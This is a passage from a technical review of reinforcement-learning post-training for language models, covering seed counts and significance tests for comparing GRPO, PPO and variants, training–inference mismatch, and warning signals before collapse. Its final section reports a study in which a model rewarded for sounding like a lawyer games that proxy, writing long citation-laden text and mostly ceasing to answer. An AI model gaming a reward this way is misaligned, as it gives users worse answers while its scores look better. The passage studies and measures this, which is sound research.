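But the drift figures for GRPO with OR also conflict with the rest of its log. Tokens that have not reached the margin α add to the loss, which ended near zero. Tokens past the margin add to another logged quantity, the mean squared target, which ended at about 1 to 1.5. If both figures describe the same tokens at the same moment as the drift, the average size of ℓ can be little more than √1.5 ≈ 1.2, not the 5 or more reported. The code may have recorded the quantities at different moments, or a fault may have inflated the drift. Until someone explains the conflict, the table is poor evidence that GRPO moves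 the policy further per update than PPO.

The paper leaves the study of KL divergence from the reference model to future work, so PPO with OR may have reached its higher reward only because it moved further from that model.

### How many runs a small difference needs

*What Broke & Why* calculates how many seeds each method needs before a gain is credible. *What Broke & Why* (2026) starts from a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 percentage points and arrives at 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. These numbers match the standard formula

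n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference. This many runs per method give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

The number of runs required depends on σ, which varies greatly between set-ups. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports scores, averaged over six maths benchmarks, for three runs each of GRPO and VC-PPO, a variant of PPO. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.4 points for each method. VC-PPO led by 0.17 points in the first pair of runs, 1.07 in the second and 1.43 in the third, an average of 0.89. Someone who saw only the first pair would have called the methods equal. Welch's test on all six runs gives a p-value of about 0.06, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if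 the methods were equally good.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also reports an average gain of 0.89 points over GRPO from three seeds, but with a p-value of 0.027. The p-value comes from a paired t-test, which is computed from the difference between the two methods within each seed. Pairing helps when runs with the same seed share some of their random variation, for example because they see the prompts in the same order. The reported p-value implies that the three differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.26 points. Three pairs leave just two degrees of freedom, so the result relies heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

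A headline result can also come from a lucky seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to rare correct solutions, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO answered 8.6 per cent correctly on a single attempt and GRPO 7.6 per cent. GRPO was ahead with the two other seeds, by 8.4 to 8.3 per cent and 8.7 to 8.2 per cent. Cue-GRPO's gain was more consistent in the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, where it led by 2.3 to 4.4 points across all three seeds.

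In *GVPO++*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran ten seeds each of GRPO and their own method, GVPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. Like OR, GVPO minimises a squared error in log-ratios, but the target for each response is proportional to how far its reward lies from the group's mean. The last two columns give the results of Welch's test on the paper's means and standard deviations.

| | GRPO | GVPO | Gain | t | p |
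|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.59 ± 1.11 | 15.56 ± 1.05 | 1.97 | 4.1 | < 0.001 |
| AMC | 44.34 ± 2.19 | 45.78 ± 2.05 | 1.44 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| MATH500 | 76.30 ± 1.35 | 77.36 ± 0.98 | 1.06 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Minerva | 35.40 ± 1.04 | 36.03 ± 1.15 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.65 ± 0.74 | 39.58 ± 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 0.04 |

In the ten-seed experiment, GVPO has a higher mean than GRPO on all five benchmarks, but only the AIME result would remain statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons. The average gain is 1.2 points. It is 5.3 points in the paper's main results, which are for a seven-billion-parameter model and include no measure of spread. The larger model may benefit more, but the ten-seed experiment is better evidence of how reliably GVPO beats GRPO.

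Reporting the best of many variants adds another source of luck. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) evaluates ways of choosing training prompts, with 12 seeds each. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary GRPO raised the average score by 10.25 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.75 to 12.33). Nine alternatives scored between 18.66 and 21.98, compared with 21.12 for GRPO. The interval implies a standard error of about 1 point. If nine equally good methods had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 1.5 points above their common average, so the best alternative's 0.86-point lead over GRPO is no evidence of an improvement.

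### A ranking that depends on where the curve ends

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace clipping with a quadratic penalty. Their method, CFPO, maximises

ρA − (|A|/2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

where ρ is the probability ratio and A the advantage. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the push fades to zero at ρ = 1.2, as OR's does at almost the same point. Past 1.2, however, CFPO pulls the token back, while OR and clipping both leave it alone.

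The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and varied the number of times training reuses each batch of rollouts, which they call iterations. GRPO's reward rose faster at first, and CFPO's caught up later. With more reuse, GRPO became unstable and then collapsed. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, for two of the instruction-tuned models.

| | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
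|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 65.6 | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 |
| CFPO, 3B | 65.8 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO, 7B | 75.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 |
| CFPO, 7B | 75.8 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

GRPO does better early in training, neither method is clearly better late in training with little batch reuse, and CFPO does better with heavy reuse. The paper does not mention repeated seeds, but its use of six models partly makes up for this. After two passes per batch, each method leads on three of the six. After eight or 16 passes, CFPO leads on all six, often by tens of points, far more than the sampling error of about 2 points on a 500-question test. CFPO can still collapse, however. Its accuracy with the untuned seven-billion-parameter model fell from 72.2 to 20.6 per cent between eight and 16 passes.

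When each method uses its best number of passes, GRPO scores higher on four of the six models and CFPO on two, with gaps below 4 points. CFPO's advantage is therefore a wider range of safe settings rather than better results at the best setting. Measuring policy drift would not have revealed this advantage. In further runs with different training software, the KL between consecutive policies was similar for both methods, although only GRPO became unstable.

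Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with clipped RLOO in an RLHF experiment on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. RLOO's reward again rose faster, and its responses grew longer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the answers, was slightly higher than CFPO's (18.2 against 17.1 per cent), but after a correction for length CFPO's was higher (11.3 against 7.3 per cent). On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the starting model scored 59.6, CFPO 55.6 and RLOO 47.0. RLOO's faster rise in reward came with a greater loss of ability, although these results too appear to come from single runs.

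### Differences on a reward–KL plot

Plots of reward against KL from the reference model have the same noise between runs. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with their method, KLQ, which also minimises a squared error. KLQ multiplies the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model by the penalty weight, adds a learned value, and fits the sum to an estimate of the total reward still to come. They prove that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO, so similar results from the two methods would not be surprising.

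Researchers compared PPO and KLQ by training one-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and on dialogue at a range of penalty weights, then plotting held-out reward against final KL. The two methods' curves differed in places, but neither rose steadily with KL. The researchers attribute most of the differences to noise and say they lacked the computing power for many repeats. Both methods took almost the same time to train, 5 hours 16 minutes each on the summaries. The default settings came from a PPO implementation, which may have put KLQ at a disadvantage.

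With GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ's responses had a higher win rate than PPO's at every penalty weight on both tasks. Brown and colleagues used the same 32 prompts per task throughout, which weakens this evidence. With 32 independent prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, and the plotted intervals are only 80 per cent confidence intervals. A quirk of the judge or the prompts would also affect the results at every weight.

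The setting λ controls how much PPO and KLQ rely on their value networks. Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that λ = 1, which uses the full observed reward, works best. Brown and colleagues instead found that 0.95 was close to the best for KLQ, although it sometimes learned faster near the start with larger values. The results may differ because the papers used different algorithms or compared runs at different stages of training.

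### Noise in the test itself

Testing the same model twice can also give different scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, largest on AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40 questions). The top of this range is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent pass-or-fail answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. One extra correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points, which is more than many claimed improvements.

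Scores also varied with hardware. Across five computing clusters, one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on small benchmarks. When they retested published models under identical conditions, RL produced little or no statistically significant gain in models that had already learned reasoning from a stronger model's outputs. Gains were larger when RL started from base checkpoints.

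Repeated evaluation does not replace repeated training. If σ_train is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_eval that between evaluations of one model, a score averaged over m evaluations has variance

σ_train² + σ_eval²/m

With σ_train = 1 point and σ_eval = 6 points, the standard deviation is 6.1 points for a single evaluation and 1.8 points for an average of 16. More evaluations cannot reduce it below 1 point, because they all test the same trained model. For the same reason, variation between checkpoints of one run is not a substitute for variation between seeds.

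Always choosing the most probable token, instead of sampling, does not make a test perfectly repeatable either. *AgriManager* (2026), which trains language models to manage simulated farms, rescored a set of models this way, and only 68 of 159 average scores were identical. The trained models' scores changed only slightly, which matters most for comparisons.

### Measuring reliability

A mean and a standard deviation can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one method ends at 0.5 in all five of its runs, and another ends at 0.6 in four runs and 0.1 in the fifth. Both average 0.5, but the second method's failure matters to anyone who can train only once. In 2020, Chan and colleagues proposed separate reliability measures for reinforcement learning, covering dispersion over time, dispersion between runs and worst-case drops.

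Simple statistics can measure how stable reward is within a run and across runs. The standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in reward measures fluctuation within a run. The largest fall from an earlier peak helps distinguish a run that fluctuates from one that collapses. A curve that reaches 0.6 and later falls to 0.1 has a drop of 0.5, even if it then recovers. Across runs, the average reward of the worst fifth estimates what an unlucky user would get.

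*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean as a replacement for the ordinary mean. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging, so that one unusual seed does not dominate. It would also drop most collapsed runs if they made up less than a quarter of the total, so a paper that uses it should also report the share of failed runs. Estimating that share takes many seeds, since a method that collapses half the time has a one-in-eight chance of showing no collapse in three runs.

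### What a fair comparison requires

Equal compute is harder to arrange than an equal number of steps. In the experiments of Rane and colleagues, GRPO generated two responses per prompt and PPO one, but GRPO's maximum response length was half of PPO's. Complete runs took between 22 and 77 minutes. Tokens generated, gradient steps and time could each rank the methods differently, so a paper should choose one measure in advance and report the others, along with KL divergence from the reference model.

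Each method needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials for each, because the same setting can restrain updates differently under different rules. PPO with a clipping range of 0.2 removes the incentive to move further at log-ratios of 0.18 and −0.22, while OR with a margin of 0.2 does so at 0.2 and −0.2. The best learning rates may differ much more. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained all three methods on the same model and data. DAPO did best, but only without its dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose responses all receive the same reward, so a comparison of default versions would have missed this result.

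The final checkpoint shows the result of training without stopping early, while the best checkpoint shows what a user could get by stopping at the right time. Researchers should choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and test it on another, so that they don't report a score that was high by luck.

Comparisons should count every run, including those that crash. *AgriManager* scores the final checkpoint of each run without selecting a better one, and if training stops early, it scores the model at that point. Excluding crashed runs would make unstable methods look better than they are. Researchers should choose the number of seeds from a pilot estimate of σ and the smallest difference worth detecting, before they see which method is ahead.

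## Signals that precede collapse under verifiable rewards

Researchers want to detect collapse before the reward falls, because a collapsed run can waste days of computing. In RLHF, the reward curve may never show the problem. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with ordinary PPO. The reward rose and the training loss settled smoothly. But when people and GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of the supervised model it started from, higher reward did not mean better answers. The policy had learned a few fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

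However, KL from the reference rose, responses grew longer and perplexity fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 5 means the policy is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity on the policy's own samples estimates entropy per token, which later studies track instead.

Zheng and colleagues found these signals by comparing good and bad runs afterwards. Early in training, length and perplexity changed in much the same way in every variant they tried, including the stable ones, so these changes did not show which runs would fail. Clipping the normalised reward at 0.3 made training look stable for a while, but the same measurements kept rising. Only a penalty on KL or entropy gave lasting stability. With a KL penalty of 0.05, answers improved while KL from the reference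 model stayed close to zero.

The over-optimisation described above was of a learned reward model. Runs with verifiable rewards also collapse, and one cause is a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them.

### Two programs, two probabilities for one token

The two programs load the same weights but give slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they round intermediate results differently and add numbers in a different order. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) simulated one source of error, the low-precision number format BF16, and found that rounding alone changed the probabilities of sampled tokens by up to about 2 per cent.

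The problem can be worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses, and the token's probability may change sharply.

For each token in a rollout, Dong and colleagues compute

ρ = π_train / π_infer

where π_train is the probability according to the training program and π_infer is the probability according to the program that wrote the rollout. Both use the weights that produced the rollout, so ρ should be exactly 1. The training–inference discrepancy is the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens in a training step.

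Small discrepancies add up over a long response. When the discrepancy is small, the KL divergence between the two programs' policies is about half its square, so a discrepancy of 0.014 corresponds to about 0.0001 nats per token, or 0.8 nats over 8,000 tokens.

The mismatch also makes the importance ratio in PPO and GRPO wrong. That ratio compares the current policy with the older version that supposedly wrote the rollout, but the code computes both probabilities with the training program. The correct ratio is

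π_train,new / π_infer,old = (π_train,new / π_train,old) · ρ

and standard GRPO leaves out ρ. Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 2 per cent and the rollout program gives it 4 per cent. The token then appears twice as often as it should, and the code fails to halve its weight. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects this by multiplying the token's term by ρ, with an upper limit so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the update.

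Dong and colleagues show that leaving out ρ adds an unintended term to the objective, approximately

Σ Cov(X, 1/ρ)

where X is a token's contribution to the intended objective. Sampling from the wrong program multiplies each X by 1/ρ on average. Since 1/ρ averages 1 over the training program's distribution, only the covariance remains. The researchers call the pursuit of this extra term "objective-level hacking", by analogy with reward hacking.

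The formula proves that the objective is biased, but it does not prove that training must widen the discrepancy, because the code treats ρ as a constant when computing the gradient. The evidence that the discrepancy grows comes from experiments.

### Runs in which the discrepancy grew

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on maths problems without a KL penalty. Each step sampled 16 responses to each of 128 problems, then made four updates. With ordinary GRPO, the discrepancy between the two programs grew from 0.0142 to 0.0266, or from about 0.8 to 2.8 nats over 8,000 tokens. TIS slowed both this growth and the decline in entropy, and it improved validation accuracy, although it does nothing to make the two programs agree.

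Clipping, which is supposed to stabilise training, made the discrepancy grow faster. Dong and colleagues kept the lower limit on the importance ratio at 0.8 and tried upper limits of 1.2, 1.24 and 1.28. The tightest limit, which clipped about 0.35 per cent of tokens by step 400, produced the fastest growth. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, clipped 8 to 15 per cent without this abnormal growth, so the amount of clipping cannot by itself explain the result. They attribute it to the uneven weighting of tokens within a response.

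They tested this explanation by adding uneven weights to a stable GSPO run. Tokens with a probability below 10 per cent received 1.2, 2 or 3 times their normal weight. The discrepancy began to grow in all three runs, faster with larger weights. Accuracy fell and did not recover. Giving these tokens no weight had a similar effect on the discrepancy. These runs are stronger evidence than the clipping comparison because the researchers created the distortion themselves.

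Random weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 did not make the discrepancy grow. Dong and colleagues conclude that bias, not variance, is the main cause. But this is a weak test of variance, because independent noise of that size raises the expected square of each token's gradient contribution by only 4 per cent.

Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, seem less vulnerable. In a seven-billion-parameter dense model, the discrepancy rose only from 0.01059 to 0.01081 over the same number of gradient steps. But that model had different pretraining and was trained on different problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

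Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a larger discrepancy distorts the token weights more, and the distorted updates then widen the discrepancy. Tokens that the training program considers improbable have the widest spread of ρ, and their average ρ falls during training. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to survival bias, because a token appears in the rollouts only if the rollout program sampled it. This explanation is incomplete, because survival bias raises the average of 1/ρ above 1 but leaves the expected average of ρ over all sampled tokens at 1. The average can fall among improbable tokens only if the rollout program gives that group more total probability than the training program does.

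The loop would explain why going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training batches did not prevent collapse. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a system without the mismatch as a baseline and found that the mismatch alone was a significant trigger of collapse. A badly placed KL estimator can also destabilise a run.

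### Which signal moved first

In one of the runs with added weights, the discrepancy had risen noticeably while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector and indicates how strongly a batch pushes on the weights. When the run later collapsed, all three were abnormal and accuracy had fallen. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend the discrepancy as the earliest warning. They don't report how many steps before the collapse it rose, or whether entropy or gradient norm changed next.

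The order may depend on the cause of the collapse. The researchers altered this run in a way they knew would increase the discrepancy, so it is unsurprising that the discrepancy changed first. The paper also mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds.

Entropy fell in the ordinary GRPO run but rose sharply in the runs with added weights, so an alarm that only detects low entropy would have missed some of the failures.

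*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes entropy, gradient norm and the discrepancy between the rollout and training programs rising together before reward declined. It traces many collapses to one or a few tokens in a response. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the rollout program and only 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens differ by about 0.001.

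These tokens can have little effect on the standard deviation of ρ. For a token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.4, ρ is 0.025, which is only 0.975 below its ideal value of 1. One such token in every hundred responses of 8,000 tokens would raise a standard deviation of 0.0140 to only 0.01404. *LongCat-Next* instead counts the responses that contain at least one token whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.4.

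A surge in response length can also warn of collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes during training rather than being constant background noise. Its method starts halving the learning rate when average response length surges, and repeats this until the rate reaches a preset minimum. Length is easy to record, but it also grows when a model learns to reason in more detail, so a surge does not always mean that training is becoming unstable.

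### Tracking bias and variance separately

In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) track bias in the average update separately from variance between samples of rollouts. To monitor bias, they measure the KL divergence between the training and rollout programs' policies, and the difference between the average log-probabilities that the two programs assign to the same response. The second measure can miss a mismatch because positive and negative differences on individual tokens can cancel out.

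To monitor variance, they record the gradient norm and an estimate of gradient variance. Computing a separate gradient for every token would be too expensive, so they approximate its squared length by

w = 1 − 2π(y) + Σ π(v)²

where π(y) is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a model can choose between two tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent. If it samples the likely token, w is 0.0002, and if it samples the unlikely one, w is 1.96. A surprising token therefore counts nearly 10,000 times as much as an expected one. Adding w over a response and multiplying by the squared advantage gives an estimate of how much that response contributes to the squared gradient.

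Their method also uses w to reduce the variance. Let W be the total of w over a response up to the current token. The baseline at that position is the average reward of the group weighted by W:

B = Σ W·r / Σ W

If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and W values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the baseline is 0.5 instead of the ordinary mean of 0.25. The correct response's advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the response with the noisiest gradient has less influence.

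Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve maths problems directly, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them with Python code over several turns. They used 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. Training collapsed with GRPO, RLOO and the other methods they compared. In the runs with code, it collapsed within about 100 steps for all but one of these methods. The new baseline kept training stable, and in the runs without code it worked about as well with groups of four responses as with groups of 32.

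The new baseline also improved the bias measures. KL between the two programs' policies stayed small, even though the method does not correct their probabilities. TIS and a related correction reduced instability on the direct problems but did not work well with code. Li and colleagues conclude that noisy updates can both cause collapse and widen the mismatch. This qualifies Dong and colleagues' conclusion that bias is the main driver, although the two studies used different models and different sources of variance.

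In these runs, an unstable method could still reach a high peak score. On the AIME 2025 competition problems without code, the new method reached 30.3 per cent and GRPO reached 25.3 per cent. A simpler baseline with one weighted average per problem reached 30.1 per cent, even though its run eventually collapsed. With code, the new method reached 28.1 per cent and GRPO reached 18.5 per cent.

The gradient norm gave little warning in these experiments because its sudden surge coincided with the collapse. A high norm can also mean either a strong learning signal or mostly noise, since the expected squared norm is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the gradient estimate. The separate variance estimate helps to tell the two apart.

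### What KL from the reference misses

KL from the reference was useful in Zheng and colleagues' PPO runs because the policy had moved far from the reference to exploit the reward model. It is much less useful when the problem lies in the latest update or in a mismatch between the training and rollout programs. The training program computes both the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, so the rollout program affects this KL only through the tokens it samples.

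KL between the two programs' policies is also much smaller than KL from the reference. A policy might be 0.05 nats per token from its reference. When the discrepancy in the 30-billion-parameter model nearly doubled, KL between the two programs' policies rose by only about 0.00025 nats per token. Noise would hide a change that small on a plot of KL from the reference.

Logging policy drift separately from the software mismatch shows whether to reduce the update size or look for a problem in the software. At the first update on a new batch, the weights have not changed, so the ordinary importance ratio is exactly 1 and any departure of the corrected ratio from 1 must come from the mismatch. If the code makes further updates on the same batch, the ordinary ratio measures how far the policy has moved, while ρ still measures the mismatch.

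Under verifiable rewards, a rise in KL divergence from the reference model can be a false alarm, because learning to reason at length may itself require moving far from that model.

### One practitioner's alarm thresholds

Few papers give numerical limits for these measurements. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives some, based on experiments on one or a few GPUs. Verma recommends intervening when entropy per token stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, treats a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.5 as the maximum, and clips the gradient norm at 1.0. According to Verma, most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Other signs include a falling spread of rewards, which also accompanies failures in agents, and more tool calls that the software cannot parse.

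Verma calls the thresholds "starting points, not universals". They may not transfer to other runs, because entropy depends on the starting model, the sampling temperature and the task. A model writing short, standard tool calls can have much lower entropy than one writing open-ended explanations and be no closer to collapse.

A KL limit of 0.5 means little without its unit and estimator. The gradient norm depends on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens, and its noise shrinks as batches grow. If the code logs the norm after clipping it at 1.0, the logged value never exceeds 1.0.

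The warning time of 30 to 100 steps does not transfer between set-ups either, because a training step may contain 32 responses in one and 2,048 in another, with one update or several. Some failures in Verma's catalogue also happen too fast for that much warning. Mixture-of-experts runs can fail in under 50 steps, and using GRPO's clipping range with GSPO can break training on the first step.

Recalibrating an alarm requires several normal runs with the same model, task and software. Researchers can set the threshold outside the usual range of these runs, then test it on other runs.

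### Testing an alarm on new collapses

Zheng, Dong, Li and their colleagues mainly look for signals in runs whose outcome they already know. They include stable runs for comparison, but none of the three teams defines an alarm in advance and counts how often it is right and wrong.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tests a fixed alarm. Wang trained agents with GRPO on simulated household tasks, adding a small reward for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt at a task failed, differences in this extra reward could dominate the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable and stopped completing tasks. With a four-billion-parameter model, the success rate peaked at 34.4 per cent at step 25, began to decline steadily around step 45 and reached zero at step 85.

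The alarm went off only when entropy had declined, prediction accuracy was at least 95 per cent, and episodes lasted at least 95 per cent of the maximum length. Wang chose the thresholds from four collapsed runs and then applied them to three others. The alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

These results are encouraging, but they come from few runs. One false alarm in 11 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from below 1 per cent to about 41 per cent. If the rate is one in 11 and 5 per cent of runs collapse, an alarm that catches every collapse would still raise nearly nine false alarms for every five correct ones. The rule is also specific to this failure, since most training runs have no prediction accuracy to monitor.

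Entropy alone would have been misleading in the same project. In one run that used an extra training loss instead of an extra reward, entropy fell to 0.04. The success rate then rose from 28 to 59 per cent between steps 65 and 72 and ranged from 59 to 87 per cent in later evaluations. Verma's threshold of 0.10 would probably have triggered an intervention before this improvement. In the collapsed runs, entropy later recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52, but the agents still failed every task.

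Entropy can even fall because of sampling noise alone. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and a random update is equally likely to make the split 60–40 or 40–60. Each answer's average probability is unchanged, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in either case. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. When every response gets the same reward and there is no baseline, expected entropy falls under certain conditions even though the average update is zero. A single update can still raise entropy.

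A run can recover after its success rate falls to zero. Wang trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the extra loss, using three different seeds. One run scored zero in three consecutive evaluations between steps 20 and 30, then recovered and reached 85 per cent in the final test. The other two ended at zero, including one that had reached 71.9 per cent before it collapsed. A rule that stopped training after three consecutive zero scores would have ended the best of the three runs.

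If researchers stop every run that triggers an alarm, they can't learn which of them would have recovered. To estimate the false-alarm rate, they have to let some of those runs continue.

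## A stable run that optimised the wrong thing: legal reasoning

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately set up a smooth run that over-optimised its reward. They trained a language model on legal questions but rewarded it only for sounding like a lawyer. They also logged whether its answers were correct, but did not use that score in the updates.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

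Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on questions from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. They prompted the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". They used GRPO for 476 steps and updated only a small set of added weights. Each step used eight responses to each of four questions, and no response could exceed 256 tokens.

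A program computed the proxy reward from three counts:

proxy = 1.0 · citations + 0.7 · legal terms + 0.3 · length

Each count was converted to the number of standard deviations above or below the average across 24 responses from the starting model, capped at 3 in either direction. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

Over about 15,000 reward calls, one per response, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The proxy probably started below zero because the 24 baseline responses happened to contain more citations, averaging 0.25 each, compared with 0.06 on the test questions.

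### What the model learned to do

Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on 320 new questions before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

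The model had mostly stopped answering. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, reaching zero on nine. In one example, a question about a consumer contract, the untrained model wrote only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words about the relevant clause without giving an answer. Its response still had a higher proxy reward, about −0.2 compared with about −1.1 for the two-word answer. It contained no citations or listed legal terms, so the difference came entirely from length, with each extra word adding about 0.0045.

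It is unclear whether the model learned to avoid answering or reached the token limit before it could answer. Average response length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256, the limit. Because the answer had to come last, the limit would often have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk's conference abstract calls the collapse strategic, but their full paper leaves both explanations open. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help decide between them.

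The paper proves that never answering is optimal under this proxy. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, legal terms and length with or without an answer, so a long response that ends with an answer scores just as well as one that doesn't. The proof therefore shows that the proxy does not discourage abstention, but not that the proxy favours abstention over answering at the same length. The token limit makes a long response and a final answer compete for space.

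The 86 extra words added about 0.4 points to the proxy reward, less than a fifth of its total rise of about 2.2. Most of the rest must have come from citations and legal terms. The reward for length probably did the most damage, even though it contributed little to the increase.

The higher accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. That accuracy is based on about 35 answers, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 79 per cent. On a smaller test set, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54 to 20 per cent, but the trained model answered only five of those questions. The experiment also used a single random seed.

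### Why the true reward stayed flat

The true reward fell only slightly when accuracy collapsed, because of how it scored unanswered questions. Before training, the model got 160 of the 320 test questions right and 128 wrong, and left 32 unanswered, for an average true reward of (160 − 128)/320 = 0.10. After training, it got 23 right and 12 wrong, an average of 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the true reward fell by only 0.07. The model had been close to guessing before training, and a guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0 on average, the same as no answer.

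If the gold score had been 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.07. Whether gold reward stalled or fell in this run therefore depends on the score given to a non-answer. That score also affects whether the run counts as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal definition that requires true reward to fall, so a proxy that rises while true reward stays exactly level would not qualify.

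### The rolling correlation

Sahoo and Shenk propose two measures for detecting over-optimisation, both of which require the true reward. The first is the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window:

correlation = Cov(proxy, true) / (sd(proxy) · sd(true))

The window was 128 entries, or about four training steps. The correlation stayed close to zero for most of the run and ended at −0.02. For 128 independent pairs of unrelated scores, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero.

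A correlation near zero shows that the two scores are decoupled, but not that training did harm. The calculation subtracts each score's average within the window, which removes most of any long-term trend. Suppose the true reward falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 over 15,000 responses. Within a window of 128 responses, it falls by only about 0.004, so the correlation would be the same as if the true reward had stayed at 0.5 throughout.

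Abstention also leaves the measure with little data. When the model answers 11 per cent of questions, only about 14 of the 128 true rewards differ from zero. If it answers none, the true reward has no variance and the correlation is undefined. Each window mixes about 16 questions, whereas GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same question. A proxy could therefore correlate with correctness only because easier questions are more likely to prompt citations, and still give GRPO no useful signal.

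### The regret gap

The second measure, the regret gap, compares the gain in proxy reward with the gain that the true reward would predict:

regret gap = [P(t) − P(0)] − α · [T(t) − T(0)]

P and T are the smoothed proxy and true rewards. α is Cov(P, T)/Var(T) over the first tenth of training, the slope of the least-squares line predicting the proxy from the true reward. If α is 2 and the true reward has risen by 0.3, the expected proxy gain is 0.6. If the proxy has actually risen by 1.0, the regret gap is 0.4.

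In the legal run, the gap reached nearly 2 and ended at about 1.1. Sahoo and Shenk interpret the final value as 1.1 points of proxy reward with no matching gain in true reward. The gap equals the whole proxy gain whenever the true reward is flat, so, like the correlation, it does not establish harm. It is also in the proxy's units, so doubling every proxy score would double it.

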